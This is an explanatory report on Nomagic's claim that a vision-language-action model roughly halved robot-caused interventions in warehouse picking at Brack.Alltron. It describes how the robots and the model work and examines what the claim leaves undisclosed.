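# Nomagic's claim that a vision-language-action model halved robot-caused interventions in warehouses

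## What Nomagic announced in July 2026, and what its robots do

Nomagic is a Polish company that builds warehouse robots, chiefly arms that take products out of storage bins and pack them for shipping. In July 2026 it said that a new AI model had roughly halved how often its robots get stuck because of their own failures and need a person's help. The model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

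The business magazine Fortune reported the news on 8 July 2026. *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) named the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron as the model's first customer. Nomagic told the magazine that it was among the first companies in the world to run VLAs in live production rather than in a laboratory or a staged demonstration.

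Much of this was under way before July. On 16 April Nomagic (2026) appointed Markus Wulfmeier, formerly a robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, to the new post of chief scientist to lead its research on VLAs. On 11 May Nomagic (2026) announced that Brack.Alltron was bringing VLAs into its live warehouse operations. Going by these dates, the model had been at work for about eight weeks or more when Fortune published the halving. That figure was new, since the May release has no figure for stoppages.

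### The lab

Nomagic set up its AI research lab earlier in the year, according to Fortune and The Next Web, but the July coverage also gave many readers the impression that the lab had just been founded. Fortune's headline had the words "new AI lab", and so did the opening of The Next Web's *Nomagic’s warehouse robots got an AI brain* (2026), which retold the Fortune story the same day. Both articles mention the earlier founding further down, but neither gives a date. The closest indication is Wulfmeier's appointment in April, since he runs the lab.

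Wulfmeier has a doctorate in engineering from Oxford and was a core member of the team behind Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's family of models for robots. According to the April release, he helped shape the models' post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of general data. At Nomagic, he is to train VLAs on the company's recordings from working warehouses and extend its use of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward.

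The lab's work goes on in Warsaw and Zurich. Nomagic's *Solving edge cases is solving robotics*, a page about its technology, lists three lines of research at the two sites: VLAs, the prediction of whether a robot's action will succeed, and early work on world models, which predict how a scene will change. The Zurich site is the newer one. Web Summit's *Nomagic.AI CEO and Co-Founder, Kacper Nowicki, Announces New Breakthrough in Physical AI*, a summary of a conference talk from May 2026, describes it as just opening. The same summary puts Nomagic's engineers and researchers at more than 80, but that is the whole company's technical staff and not the lab's. (Software wrote the summary from an automatic transcript, and it misspells Wulfmeier's name, so its numbers need some caution.)

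In *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, Wulfmeier lists the open questions the lab is meant to investigate: how little new data it takes to adapt a model already working in a warehouse, what carries over from one site or type of robot to the next, and whether a robot that predicts its own failures could also learn to correct them. He calls the strategy behind these questions mastery-first, which means perfecting one task in real use before widening the scope.

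Nomagic has a second research group, separate from the lab in the July news. Marek Cygan, a co-founder and professor, leads this group, which Nomagic calls its University Lab. It is a partnership with a Polish technical university in which doctoral students and engineers work together. The group also studies VLAs, along with two-armed robots.

### The company

According to a European Investment Bank profile of Nomagic, the idea for the company dates to 2016, when Kacper Nowicki, who had worked at Google, read a research paper about controlling robots with deep neural networks. He brought in Cygan, who had won competitions in algorithms and machine learning, and Tristan d'Orgeval, an experienced startup executive. The three founded Nomagic in 2017. Nowicki is chief executive, and *Nomagic*, a page by the investor Faraday Partners, lists Cygan as chief AI officer and d'Orgeval as chief strategy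 officer. The company has its European headquarters in Warsaw and its American headquarters in Sandy Springs, Georgia.

Investors have put more than $84 million into Nomagic. A $22 million round in 2022 brought the total to just over $30 million. In February 2025 Nomagic (2025) announced another $44 million, in a round led by the venture capital arm of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Another $10 million followed in February 2026, two months before Wulfmeier's appointment. Vestbee's *Polish firm Nomagic raises $10M to boost warehouse robotics* (2026) lists developing VLAs as one use of the money.

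Nomagic provides its robots as a service, under continuing contracts, and its own staff monitor them remotely. This matters for the July announcement because, if Nomagic pays the people who help a stuck robot, it presumably bears part of the cost of each stoppage, along with the warehouse.

Nomagic's customers include the fashion sellers Asos and Zalando, the logistics contractors Arvato and Fiege, and the Norwegian retailer Komplett. Zalando is the largest of them by published numbers. Nomagic (2025) disclosed in October 2025 that Zalando had also taken a minority stake in the company as part of the $44 million round.

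The size of Nomagic's fleet can't be worked out from its announcements. Nine robots were due to be live at Zalando by the end of 2025. Zalando (2026) said in March that the first ten were in use, in Germany and Italy, and that it would install up to 50 across its European network. The summary of the May talk lists about 20 at Zalando and 17 at an unnamed customer. For Brack.Alltron, the site that matters most here, Nomagic's *Brack.Alltron Case Study* mentions "multiple additional" robots planned for 2025 but gives no number.

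The published pick counts conflict. In an October 2025 release, Nomagic reported that the Zalando pilot averaged 10,000 picks a day. In a release five months later, Zalando reported 100,000 a day for the pilot. In July 2026 Nomagic told Fortune that its robots made two million picks a month at Zalando, or about 67,000 a day, probably with a larger fleet by then. The figure of 100,000 is therefore hard to accept as a daily average for the pilot, though it might describe a peak day or contain an extra zero.

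The July coverage also mentions the IFOY Award, an industry prize that Nomagic won in June 2026 for a robot that picks up two-piece shoeboxes without losing the lid. Nomagic (2026) attributes the robot's ability to computer vision and a special gripper. Wulfmeier's essay describes adapting the VLA to the shoebox gripper as future work, so the prize is not evidence about the model at Brack.Alltron.

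### One order at Brack.Alltron

Brack.Alltron had 1,292 employees and revenue of 1.16 billion Swiss francs in 2025. It sells computers, office supplies, garden equipment, toys and pet food. Its main warehouse is in a former Lego plant in Willisau, near Lucerne, and much of the stock sits in an automated storage system made by AutoStore. Bins stand in deep stacks under an aluminium grid. Wheeled robots drive over the grid at about three metres a second, pull up the bin needed for an order and bring it to a workstation, called a port. In a description from around 2019, AutoStore listed 500,000 bins, about 400 robots and 52 ports for a range of more than 80,000 products.

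AutoStore's robots carry bins but never touch the goods inside, so a person or machine at the port has to take out the right item. Nomagic's arms do this job, which is called piece picking. They did it at Brack.Alltron well before anyone there used a VLA. Nomagic announced the Brack.Alltron arms with its 2022 funding round.

Suppose a customer orders a charging cable. The cable arrives at the port in a bin with up to eight compartments, each holding a different product. A camera takes a picture, and Nomagic's software finds the cable's compartment and works out where the arm can grip the package, a calculation that takes milliseconds according to Computer&amp;Automation's *fully automated pick and place processes*. If the package needs a different gripping tool from the last one, the arm changes tools, which Nomagic says takes less than a second. The arm then lifts the cable out and passes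 it in front of a scanner, which reads the barcode to confirm that it is the product ordered. The arm then places the cable in a shipping carton, turned to waste as little space as possible.

inVISION's *Automated Picking at AutoStore Systems*, a trade-fair item from 2023, gives the speed at this retailer as up to 200 items an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Nomagic has since claimed more for the same product line. The Robot Report's *Nomagic raises $44M to scale European picking robot deployments* (2025) passes on a figure of up to 500 picks an hour, about one every seven seconds, without tying it to any one site.

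### Why the robot gets stuck

This work is trivial for a person but hard for a robot because the products vary so much. One order at Brack.Alltron can contain several distinct products, or stock keeping units (SKUs), that each need a different tool. The range also changes with the seasons, so the robot keeps having to handle packages that its software has no record of. The compartments add to the difficulty, because the arm has little room to manoeuvre in an eighth of a bin and still has to keep up its pace.

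Nomagic's *Library of Chaos*, a page about the company's collection of difficult cases, describes items that arrive stuck together, crushed out of shape or wrapped in reflective film. Some lie label-down at the bottom of a nearly empty bin, where a scanner cannot read the label. A plastic bag changes shape as the arm lifts it, and the lid of an unsealed box shifts.

Nomagic calls such a situation an edge case, meaning an uncommon one that the normal picking routine cannot handle. Each kind of edge case is rare, but there are a great many kinds, and together they cause much of the trouble. People in the field call this the long tail. In the summary of his May talk, Nowicki puts edge cases at less than 1% of the robots' operations.

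When the routine fails, the robot stops and a person has to help. That help is an intervention, and it is robot-caused when the robot's own failure made it necessary. A power cut or a fault in the AutoStore grid would presumably not count, though Nomagic has published no exact definition. The helper often works remotely. Nomagic promises in *Picking for AutoStore™* that remote operators will monitor every robot, and says on its picking product page that they diagnose and solve problems in real time. Some problems, such as a package that has fallen out of reach, surely need someone on site.

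The Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron runs its robots with no staff in the building on Sundays, on holidays and in the early morning, in what Nomagic calls High Autonomy Mode. Customers keep ordering over the weekend, when the warehouse is mostly closed, and the work would otherwise pile up for Monday. Swiss law also restricts Sunday work by people. The case study that describes this mode lists the robots due in 2025 as future additions, so the unattended shifts predate the VLA's announcement by a year or more. During these shifts, a robot that no remote operator can free will presumably stand idle until people return. Stops are expensive even when staff are present. Wulfmeier told Fortune that the economics of automation often collapse if a robot needs a person as little as once an hour.

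Nomagic and its customer kept the older picking software, which Nomagic calls the classical stack. That software has separate modules for seeing, choosing a grasp, planning a movement and checking the result. Nomagic used the VLA for the most common edge cases, and says the rate of robot-caused interventions in live operation fell by roughly half.

The company conceded to Fortune that its VLAs do not yet reach 99.9% success on their own, so it relies on what it calls a harness to make up the difference. In the Fortune article, the harness is the classical stack, which catches the model's errors and enforces safety. Nomagic's technology page uses the word for the remote operators, the monitoring and the software updates. In practice, it covers both the software and the people around the model. In his May talk, Nowicki showed a robot under the VLA's control slowly working in an item that was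 too big to drop into its bin in the usual way.

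## How the new model and the older picking software share the work

What the VLA can add to the classical stack depends on where routine picks fail. Nomagic has not published failure rates for each step, but Amazon's robotics division has published some for its own warehouse robots. Those robots work in much the same way on somewhat different tasks, so their rates can indicate where a picking system fails, but not how often Nomagic's does.

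### A routine pick, step by step

The software first has to tell the items apart. Cameras above the bin record a colour image and a depth image, which gives the distance to each point, and a trained model divides the picture into segments, ideally one per item. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) describe this set-up at Amazon, where robots pick from unsorted piles. Crowding causes mistakes here. In *The Last Few Percent*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Wulfmeier give examples from packed boxes at Nomagic's customers: an item lying across another can make the lower one look like two, and a small item on top of a larger one can blend into it. The robot might then aim at the gap between two products or try to lift both at once.

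The software then generates candidate grasps. For a suction gripper, each candidate specifies a point on the item, the gripper's angle and which suction cups to switch on. A second model estimates each candidate's chance of success, and the robot normally takes one of the best. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on about 275,000 picks by working robots, with roughly 11 successes for every failure. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) lists properties that predict a good seal, such as a flat surface and a gripper that meets it squarely. A wrinkled bag scores poorly on both. A suction cup can also land on the label and tear it off.

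The older picking software already uses a good deal of machine learning. Its grasping module, Grip AI, is a learned model. Nomagic reports a first-pick success rate of 99.4% for it but doesn't specify the products. At 200 picks an hour, that would mean about one failed first attempt an hour. A failed attempt doesn't necessarily stop the robot, because another module, Observe AI, switches to a new strategy and tries again.

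Before it moves, the arm needs a path that avoids the bin walls and the other items. Sometimes none of the candidate grasps has one. Li and colleagues found that this happened at a rate of 4.49% over a million picks, in test cells modelled on Amazon's package-sorting robots. That was about twice the rate of missed picks, in which the robot tried to move a package and failed to deliver it (2.23%), and the robot lifted more than one package at a rate of 0.84%. These robots pick from an open conveyor belt, and an arm reaching into an eighth of a bin presumably has fewer free paths.

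If a missed package falls back onto the belt, the robot loses some time and tries again. If it falls outside, it may block the cell, and a person has to come. To reduce missed picks, Li and colleagues also tested an extra model that shifted each chosen grasp slightly to raise its predicted chance of success. Over another million picks, the missed-pick rate fell to 1.80%, but the robot had no free path as often as before, and it lifted several packages at once slightly more often. A drawback of building a picker from modules is that engineers have to track down each kind of failure and fix it where it starts, which is slow when there are thousands of kinds.

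The barcode check comes next. Nomagic's *Our Technology* describes a scanner that reads all six sides of the item as the arm moves, with 99.8% accuracy. Two identical packets stuck together will still pass this check. Warehouses mostly check the count by weight, but Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Wulfmeier point out that scales work poorly with light items and need a correct weight on record for every product.

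Cameras can do the counting instead, but each false alarm sends a person to a box that was fine. Nomagic's counting system for pharmacy orders, Spot, raises a false alarm on fewer than 0.8% of correct orders. The best general vision-language models that Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Wulfmeier tested raised one on more than 8%. The same trade-off applies to a picking robot, where an overly strict check causes unnecessary stoppages.

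Finally, Nomagic's Place AI module works out where to put the item down and which way round. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot to push items onto partly full fabric shelves, a much harder job than filling a carton. The robot succeeded in 85.86% of attempts. In 9.31% it could not fit the item in but kept hold of it, so the item could go back in the queue. It dropped something in 3.77% and damaged something in 0.24%. Thin and soft items were a particular problem because they often caught on an edge without the robot's sensors detecting it.

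### When the routine fails

In *The Dataset Advantage*, Grządkowski, Nomagic's vice-president of engineering, calls the company's design a hybrid. Models built for a single job do the great majority of the work because they can deliver the hundreds of picks an hour that a warehouse needs. The system calls the VLA only in unusual situations. Brightpick, a rival robot maker, describes a similar fallback in *Our Multimodal AI Picking Stack*.

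Nomagic has not listed the edge cases it gave to the VLA. Several photographs on its technology page, some right beside the text about VLAs, are labeled "item sticking out", so that is probably one of the cases. The details of such a case are guesswork, but an invented example can illustrate the handover.

After the arm takes a product out of a bin, a long box next to it may tip up, leaving one end above the rim. The bin cannot go back into the AutoStore grid like this, because another bin may have to sit on top of it. The classical stack has nothing left to pick, and a routine for grasping and moving products may have no step for pushing one down. A simple rule in the classical stack could detect the problem, since the depth image shows something higher than the rim. The VLA might also detect it, as Nomagic credits its VLAs with detecting anomalies such as lost items and disordered bins.

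The system now gives the VLA the camera images and an instruction, perhaps "push the box down into its compartment". The model outputs a short series of movements. The arm carries out some of them, the cameras take new pictures, and the model outputs the next series. If the box slides sideways under the gripper, the new pictures show its new position and the next movements start from there. A fixed routine written by an engineer would have to allow for every angle of the box and every kind of neighbouring item.

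A separate check then compares the height of the box with the rim. If the box is below the rim, the bin leaves and no alert is sent. If it still sticks out after a few tries, the robot stops and sends an alert. According to an older Nomagic page, a remote "watcher" then looks through the cameras, takes control of the arm and repeats the pick or placement, or passes the problem to an engineer. In *Our Technology*, the company promises a response within 15 minutes and, if the robot needs hands-on attention, someone on site within 24 hours.

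### How a VLA turns images into movements

Nomagic has not described its model's design, so the best guide is research published on other VLAs in 2025 and 2026. Most of those VLAs have two parts. The larger part, the backbone, is a vision-language model that has already been trained on a huge collection of images and text. It converts patches of each camera image and pieces of the written instruction into lists of numbers called tokens, then processes them together. In the largest model tested in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each token leaves the backbone as a list of 5,120 numbers.

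The smaller part, the action expert, turns the backbone's output and the robot's current joint positions into a chunk, a short sequence of movement commands. A chunk is a table with one row per moment and one column for each part the robot can move. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, list seven columns for the joints of a typical single arm and one for its gripper. Most of the robots in their data take 30 commands a second, so a chunk of 30 rows lasts one second.

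Developers connect the backbone and the action expert in different ways. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues, the backbone condenses everything it has processed into a single summary for the action expert. Yu and colleagues give the action expert access to every token. In *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), the two parts exchange information through shared layers.

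The action expert learns from recordings of robots doing a task. Training it to minimise the average difference between its output and the recorded movement would go wrong when a task has more than one good solution. For example, if the arm passes an obstacle on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, the average path runs into the obstacle.

Flow matching, which both Yu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues use, gets round this by starting from random noise. Let $A$ be a recorded chunk and $\varepsilon$ a table of the same shape, filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the training program blends the two:

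$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. In between, it travels in a straight line with the constant velocity $A - \varepsilon$. The action expert has to predict this velocity when it receives only the blend, the value of $\tau$ and information about the scene. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, training minimises the loss

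$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau \mid Z, s, e) - (A - \varepsilon)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $\theta$ is the action expert's adjustable weights. $Z$ is the backbone's output, $s$ is the robot's state and $e$ is the robot's type. The squared double bars give the squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many recordings, random tables and values of $\tau$.

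In the warehouse there is no recorded movement to blend. The action expert starts from a fresh table of noise, $A^{0} = \varepsilon$, and follows its own predictions in $K$ equal steps. In the simplest version, each step is

$$A^{\tau + 1/K} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{K}\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau \mid Z, s, e)$$

The steps start at $\tau = 0$ and end at $\tau = 1$, when the chunk is ready for the arm. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so the arm may pass the obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next.

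Yu and colleagues use four steps. *Reducing Temporal Redundancy for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) gives eight to ten as the usual number. A single step would be faster, but it does not work well with this kind of training. At $\tau = 0$ the input is pure noise, unrelated to any particular recording, so the prediction with the smallest error points to the average of all the suitable movements. One full step lands exactly on that average, and the arm in the example would hit the obstacle. *Mean-Flow based One-Step Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes this loss of quality with fewer steps as a key bottleneck for controlling robots in real time.

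The backbone's general training matters in a warehouse because products keep arriving that no robot has handled. Lin and colleagues, at Toyota Research Institute, compared 89 VLAs in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 trials on real robots. The models did better at unfamiliar tasks and in changed surroundings when image-and-text data or recordings from other types of robot were added to their training. Training on robot data alone eroded what the backbone had learned about images and language.

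### What size and delay mean for a working robot

The arm has to wait for each chunk unless the software prepares the next one while the arm is still moving. Yu and colleagues measured the delay with backbones of different sizes. A chunk took 115 milliseconds with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 216 milliseconds with 552 billion. The delay less than doubled for a backbone 276 times the size, partly because the large backbone uses only part of its network for each token, and partly because it runs once per chunk while only the action expert repeats its steps. But the large model needed four data-centre processors instead of one, and on a real robot the delay rose to 384 milliseconds.

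Even a modest model can run slower on the small computers built into robots. In *AdaVLA* (2026), ten steps of the action expert in π0.5, a widely used VLA, took 558 milliseconds, not counting the backbone. *MambaAct* (2026) replaced this action expert with one a tenth the size, which cut the time for these steps by 58.8% in real use without lowering the robot's success rate.

Suppose that pushing down the white box takes 20 chunks. The arm would spend about 4 seconds waiting if it waited 216 milliseconds for each chunk, and about 11 seconds if it waited 558. That would be a long delay on a routine pick, for which the robot at Brack.Alltron had about 18 seconds in 2023, but it hardly matters in rare cases. If one pick in a hundred took an extra minute, the average pick would take 0.6 seconds longer, and the alternative is a remote operator who may need up to 15 minutes to respond.

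A bigger model can also save time by fumbling less. Yu and colleagues had a two-armed robot plug in a charger. It succeeded in nine of ten trials with the largest backbone and four of ten with the smallest, though with so few trials some of the gap could be luck. The largest of the three models they tried on the robot had the longest delay per chunk, but its successful trials took a median of 114 seconds, against 132 for a version of π0.5, because it lined up the plug faster.

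General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also control robots, but they reason in text and review their actions as they go, which Yu and colleagues describe as slow and costly. Yu and colleagues' model goes directly from images to movements.

### The harness

A model that goes directly from images to movements has no separate step to check whether the path is clear, and it does not indicate whether the job is done. The harness around it has to handle both. Wulfmeier says the harness also lets the company test the model safely in live operation while the model is still improving.

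Nomagic has not explained how its software enforces safety. Usually, a conventional program runs between the model and the motors and slows down or blocks any command that is too fast or too forceful, or that would move the arm outside its permitted area. These limits work no matter how wrong the model is. The Amazon shelf robot has similar safeguards for its mostly hand-engineered movements. A controller regulates how hard the robot pushes, and before it inserts an item, the software checks whether the space it has made is wide enough. If it isn't, the robot keeps the item and sends it back.

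The harness makes even a mediocre VLA useful because the model works on cases that would otherwise go to a person. If the model fails and the harness detects the failure, a person helps a little later than they would have without the model. A model that solved half of the cases it received would spare people half of those calls. An accuracy of 80% would be very good for a model that only gets cases in which the robot is already stuck. Wulfmeier told Kahn that 80% is basically useless in a real warehouse, which is true of a model that does all the picking.

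This reasoning holds only if the harness notices the failure and the failed attempt has not made matters worse. Those conditions can be hard to meet. About two thirds of the Amazon shelf robot's failed attempts were harmless because the item stayed in the gripper, but the rest ended in a drop, damage or some other defect. Hudson and colleagues found that drops generally had the same root causes as the harmless failures, except that the robot had not detected the lack of space and had carried on. A VLA that pressed too hard on the white box could crush it or flip it onto the floor. Someone on site would then have to fix a problem that a remote operator might have solved in a minute.

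Nomagic's technology page also lists continuous A/B testing as part of the harness. In an A/B test, some robots or picks use the new version of the software and others use the old one, so engineers can compare the results. The older page on remote operations describes such tests before weekly updates. These tests are especially useful for a VLA because retraining a neural network on new cases can make it worse at old ones, and engineers can't detect that by reading its code.

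Nomagic uses the word "harness" for both software and people, so its claim can be read two ways. Nowicki told Fortune that the harness clears the 99.9% bar "from day one". If the harness includes remote operators, this could mean that almost every order gets filled, sometimes with human help. If it is only software, the robots almost never need a person. Wulfmeier's essay fits the second reading better, since he writes that the harness keeps the system above "the autonomy threshold". But the classical stack can do little with a case it already failed to handle unless the VLA has moved the item into a better position, so a person still has to deal with the cases neither can solve.

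Nowicki and Wulfmeier both expect stronger models to make parts of the harness unnecessary over time. They say this has begun to happen with AI that works only on computers. It seems plausible for the remote operators, who would get fewer calls, and for the routines engineers wrote to handle particular kinds of failure. Wulfmeier writes that Nomagic's models already do better than the classical stack in some respects, though he does not name them. Limits on speed and force are likely to last longer, because even a very good model will occasionally make a dangerous mistake. The fast grasping models may stay too. Grządkowski defends them for their speed, and a more reliable VLA would not remove that advantage unless it was also faster.

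### What Nomagic has not disclosed

Some developers publish a great deal about their VLAs. Wu and colleagues describe their model's architecture in detail and offer the finished model for download. They report training it on about 50,000 hours of recordings from 20 types of robot and 10,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands.

Nomagic has published nothing comparable about the model at Brack.Alltron. Its architecture and size are unknown, so the division into a backbone and an action expert is a likely guess. According to Nomagic's technology page, the model runs on site rather than in a distant data centre, which would be easier with a few billion parameters than with hundreds of billions. Wulfmeier writes that Nomagic builds directly on generalist models, so the company may have adapted a model that someone else trained.

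In its release on Wulfmeier's appointment, Nomagic (2026) describes a plan to use new demonstrations as training data, in addition to recordings from its warehouses. The company announced the deployment less than four weeks later (Nomagic, 2026), so much of the deployed model's training had probably taken place before Wulfmeier arrived. Neither release gives the amount of data or the number of demonstrations.

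Nomagic has also not disclosed the rule that decides when the VLA takes over, which matters more than the model's size for interpreting the halving. If the VLA takes over only when the robot would otherwise have requested human help, every success removes one intervention. If it takes over earlier, at the first sign of anything unusual, some of the successes will be cases that the classical stack would have solved on a second try, and some of the failures will be new stoppages that the VLA caused. Nomagic has not said how often the VLA takes over or how often it then succeeds.

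## What the company and its customer have reported

Nomagic has not disclosed how often the VLA takes over, so readers have to judge the claimed halving mostly by what the company and Brack.Alltron have said about it. Their statements resemble a medical case report, in which a doctor describes how one patient did after a treatment, with no untreated patients for comparison. A promising case report is a good reason to run a trial, but it is weak evidence of what caused the improvement or how large the effect would be in other patients.

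### Three versions of one statement

Fortune published the fullest version of the claim. Kahn writes that Nomagic aimed the VLA at the most common edge cases and that, according to the company, this has "roughly halved the rate of these robot-caused interventions in live operations".

The Next Web reported the story the same day under a headline saying that the new AI "halved the calls for human help". The article restores the word "roughly" and notes that the claims are Nomagic's own, but it doesn't mention that Nomagic aimed the model at particular situations.

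The third version is on Nomagic's web page about the Library of Chaos, the collection of difficult cases that it uses as training data. Nomagic feeds these cases into what it calls its AI Brain and into its VLA models, and says this is why it could "roughly halve robot-caused interventions in live operations". The page has no date and does not name Brack.Alltron.

| Version | What fell by about half | What brought it down | Where |
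|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, in Fortune | The rate of "these robot-caused interventions" | A VLA aimed at the most common edge cases | "Live operations", with Brack.Alltron as the first deployment |
| The Next Web | The rate at which robots stall for human help | The VLA | Live warehouses, in the plural |
| Nomagic, on its website | "Robot-caused interventions" | Difficult cases fed into the AI Brain and the VLA models | "Live operations", no site named |

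All three reports of the figure trace back to Nomagic. The Next Web cites Fortune, where Kahn attributes the figure to the company without citing any data from Brack.Alltron or any outside check. His article also shares some distinctive wording with Nomagic's page, so he was probably working from a company text. The agreement among the three reports therefore adds no evidence for the figure.

### What exactly fell by half

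The word "these" in Fortune's sentence is ambiguous. "These" interventions could include every time a robot gets stuck and calls for help, since Kahn has just defined edge cases that way. They could also include only the most common edge cases, because, according to the same sentence, Nomagic aims the VLA only at those. In that case, the robots would still get stuck as often as before in all other situations, and total robot-caused interventions could have fallen by much less than half.

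The wording on Nomagic's own page fits the broader meaning better, since the sentence doesn't include "these" or mention targeted cases. But Nomagic also attributes the halving to something broader than the VLA, its AI Brain. The company doesn't define the term, which presumably includes the learned grasping models that predate the VLA. Better grasping could then account for part of the halving, perhaps over a longer time and at more sites than Brack.Alltron. Wulfmeier claims less in his essay, where he writes that the VLA resolves "targeted edge cases" at one paying customer and gives no figure.

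The narrower meaning fits Wulfmeier's account and most of Fortune's sentence, and the broader one fits Nomagic's page. The wording alone cannot settle it.

Interventions could also have fallen without any improvement in the software if Nomagic had removed the most troublesome products from the list that its robots may attempt. The page on the Library of Chaos provides some reassurance, since the company writes in the same sentence that it sustains coverage of more than 95%. Two years earlier, in The Next Web's *The race to power Europe’s warehouses with robots* (2024), co-founder Tristan d'Orgeval named 95% as the point at which the robots bring customers significant value. But the company's coverage figure is a general one, and Nomagic has not published the coverage at Brack.Alltron before and after the VLA.

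### What the claim leaves out

Nomagic has not published the intervention rate before the drop. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the robots still need too many interventions to work alone, or whether they needed so few before that halving them saved little.

Nomagic also has not specified whether the rate is per pick or per hour, and one can change without the other. D'Orgeval said in 2024 that the company's robots picked an average of 650 items an hour, while the one at Brack.Alltron picked up to 200 an hour in 2023. At the same rate per pick, a robot picking 650 items an hour would get stuck more than three times as often per hour as one picking 200. The hourly rate could therefore fall just because orders were slow and the robots were idle.

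Nomagic also does not say what period the count covers. If it began with the announcement in May, it covers at most about eight weeks. It may have begun earlier, because Nomagic wrote in May that the retailer was "now scaling" its use of VLAs, which suggests that some were already running. The dates matter because the retailer's range changes with the seasons. If Nomagic compared early summer with the previous winter, the robots were handling different goods in each.

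Aiming at the most common edge cases raises a related problem. If the engineers chose the problems that had stopped the robots most often in recent weeks, some of those would have been unusually frequent just then, perhaps because of one badly packed product, and would have become rarer without any new model. This is called regression to the mean, and it makes almost any treatment look better when people apply it at the worst moment.

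Nomagic has also not said how many robots or sites the figure covers. With a handful of robots, a few bad days can noticeably change the rate. In August 2024 d'Orgeval would say only that customers were using fewer than 100 of the company's arms, though he told The Next Web he thought the number could triple within six months.

### No comparison group

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group, because the rest of the system was probably improving as well. In 2024, about half a dozen of Nomagic's test arms practised picking thousands of times every night. Engineers checked the results in the morning, and if the new algorithms had worked, the company uploaded them to its live system. If Nomagic still works like this, the classical stack would have kept changing while the VLA was being introduced, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute both improvements to the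 VLA.

The A/B tests that Nomagic lists as part of its harness could separate them, and one for the VLA would be fairly easy to design. Whenever a targeted edge case came up, the software would randomly assign it, with equal odds, either to the VLA or to whatever the system did before the VLA existed. Both groups would have the same robots, products, season and classical stack, so a clear difference in the number of interventions would almost certainly come from the VLA. The company may well have run a test like this, but it has not published one for the halving or said whether the figure comes from one.

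### Whose help counts

A remote operator can free many stuck robots without anyone walking over to them. If Nomagic counts remote help as an intervention, the halving means less human work overall. If it counts only on-site help, the rate could have fallen because remote operators took over more of the work, even if the robots did no better on their own.

The different versions of the claim don't resolve this. Nomagic writes of "interventions" and The Next Web of "calls", which are not quite the same. A remote operator who notices a package slipping, for example, can intervene without a call from the robot.

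The term "robot-caused" needs a definition as well. In 2024 d'Orgeval said that a robot was not at fault if it correctly picked up a package someone had left open and a pair of shorts fell out. Yet in March of that year, when Nomagic (2024) announced an €8 million research loan from the European Investment Bank, it listed boxes that open during handling among the picking errors its software was meant to correct. The two situations are similar enough that the same spilled item could count as the robot's failure or the packer's. If many stoppages are like this, the intervention rate depends a good deal on who classifies them, and on whether they classified them the same way before and after Nomagic introduced the VLA.

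### What the customer has said

Brack.Alltron's public testimony on its robots' independence consists mainly of two quotations, neither of which contains a figure for stoppages.

The better-known quotation is from Roland Brack, the founder and owner. He says the goal used to be only to minimise manual intervention, but now the robots "truly understand their environment", and "This intelligence allows us to run autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays". Fortune printed these words directly after reporting the halving, as his verdict on the VLA. They come from a release that Nomagic issued in May, two months before it made the halving public, so Brack was not commenting on that figure. Press offices also tend to polish quotations in releases, and sometimes write them.

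A bigger problem is that the Sunday shifts predate the VLA's known use. The robots were already working unattended in High Autonomy Mode when Nomagic wrote its case study of the retailer, and the case study does not mention VLAs. It is undated, but Nomagic probably wrote it in 2024 or early 2025, judging by the robots it lists as planned.

The second quotation, from the same case study, is by Julien Chevalley, who is responsible for engineering and outbound operations at Brack.Alltron. He calls the robots indispensable and describes them as "running autonomously even during nights and weekends". Nomagic now repeats this sentence on its technology page, under a line about the world's first item-manipulation VLA in production. The case study's account of the robots doesn't mention a VLA, but readers of the technology page will naturally take the quotation as praise for it.

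Other documents support this order of events. The loan Nomagic announced in March 2024 was meant to pay for ReactAI, a system that monitors video of the robot and detects errors such as a wrong item, two items instead of one, or products glued together, so that the robot could correct them itself. Nomagic planned to extend the video monitoring to its whole fleet so that robots could work for hours during night and weekend shifts without operators present. The European Investment Bank (2024) describes the technology more loosely, as software that lets standard robotic arms handle many kinds of goods without instructions for each product. In the bank's release, Nomagic's co-founder Marek Cygan confirms that the company would use the loan to bring the technology to working robots.

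In February 2025, Nomagic named Brack among several customers where it had reached deployment milestones, again without mentioning VLAs. When Nomagic (2026) appointed Wulfmeier on 16 April 2026, it still described VLAs as models he would help train and validate. The earliest dated announcement of a VLA in use in a customer's warehouse is from May 2026.

The VLA therefore almost certainly did not make unattended Sundays possible at Brack.Alltron. An unannounced trial could have started before May 2026, but only one that started at least a year earlier could change this conclusion. Nomagic had been working towards unattended shifts by other means since at least 2024, and the retailer already had them.

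The VLA may still have improved these shifts. When nobody is in the building, a robot that can push a protruding item back into its bin might keep working until Monday instead of standing idle from Sunday morning. Brack may have meant something like this, and it is compatible with the rest of the May release, where Nomagic calls work outside normal hours a defining feature of the whole collaboration and credits its "systems" in general. Brack.Alltron could show an improvement with simple records from before and after the VLA, such as the number of orders its robots complete on an average Sunday or the hours they spend waiting for help, but it has published neither.

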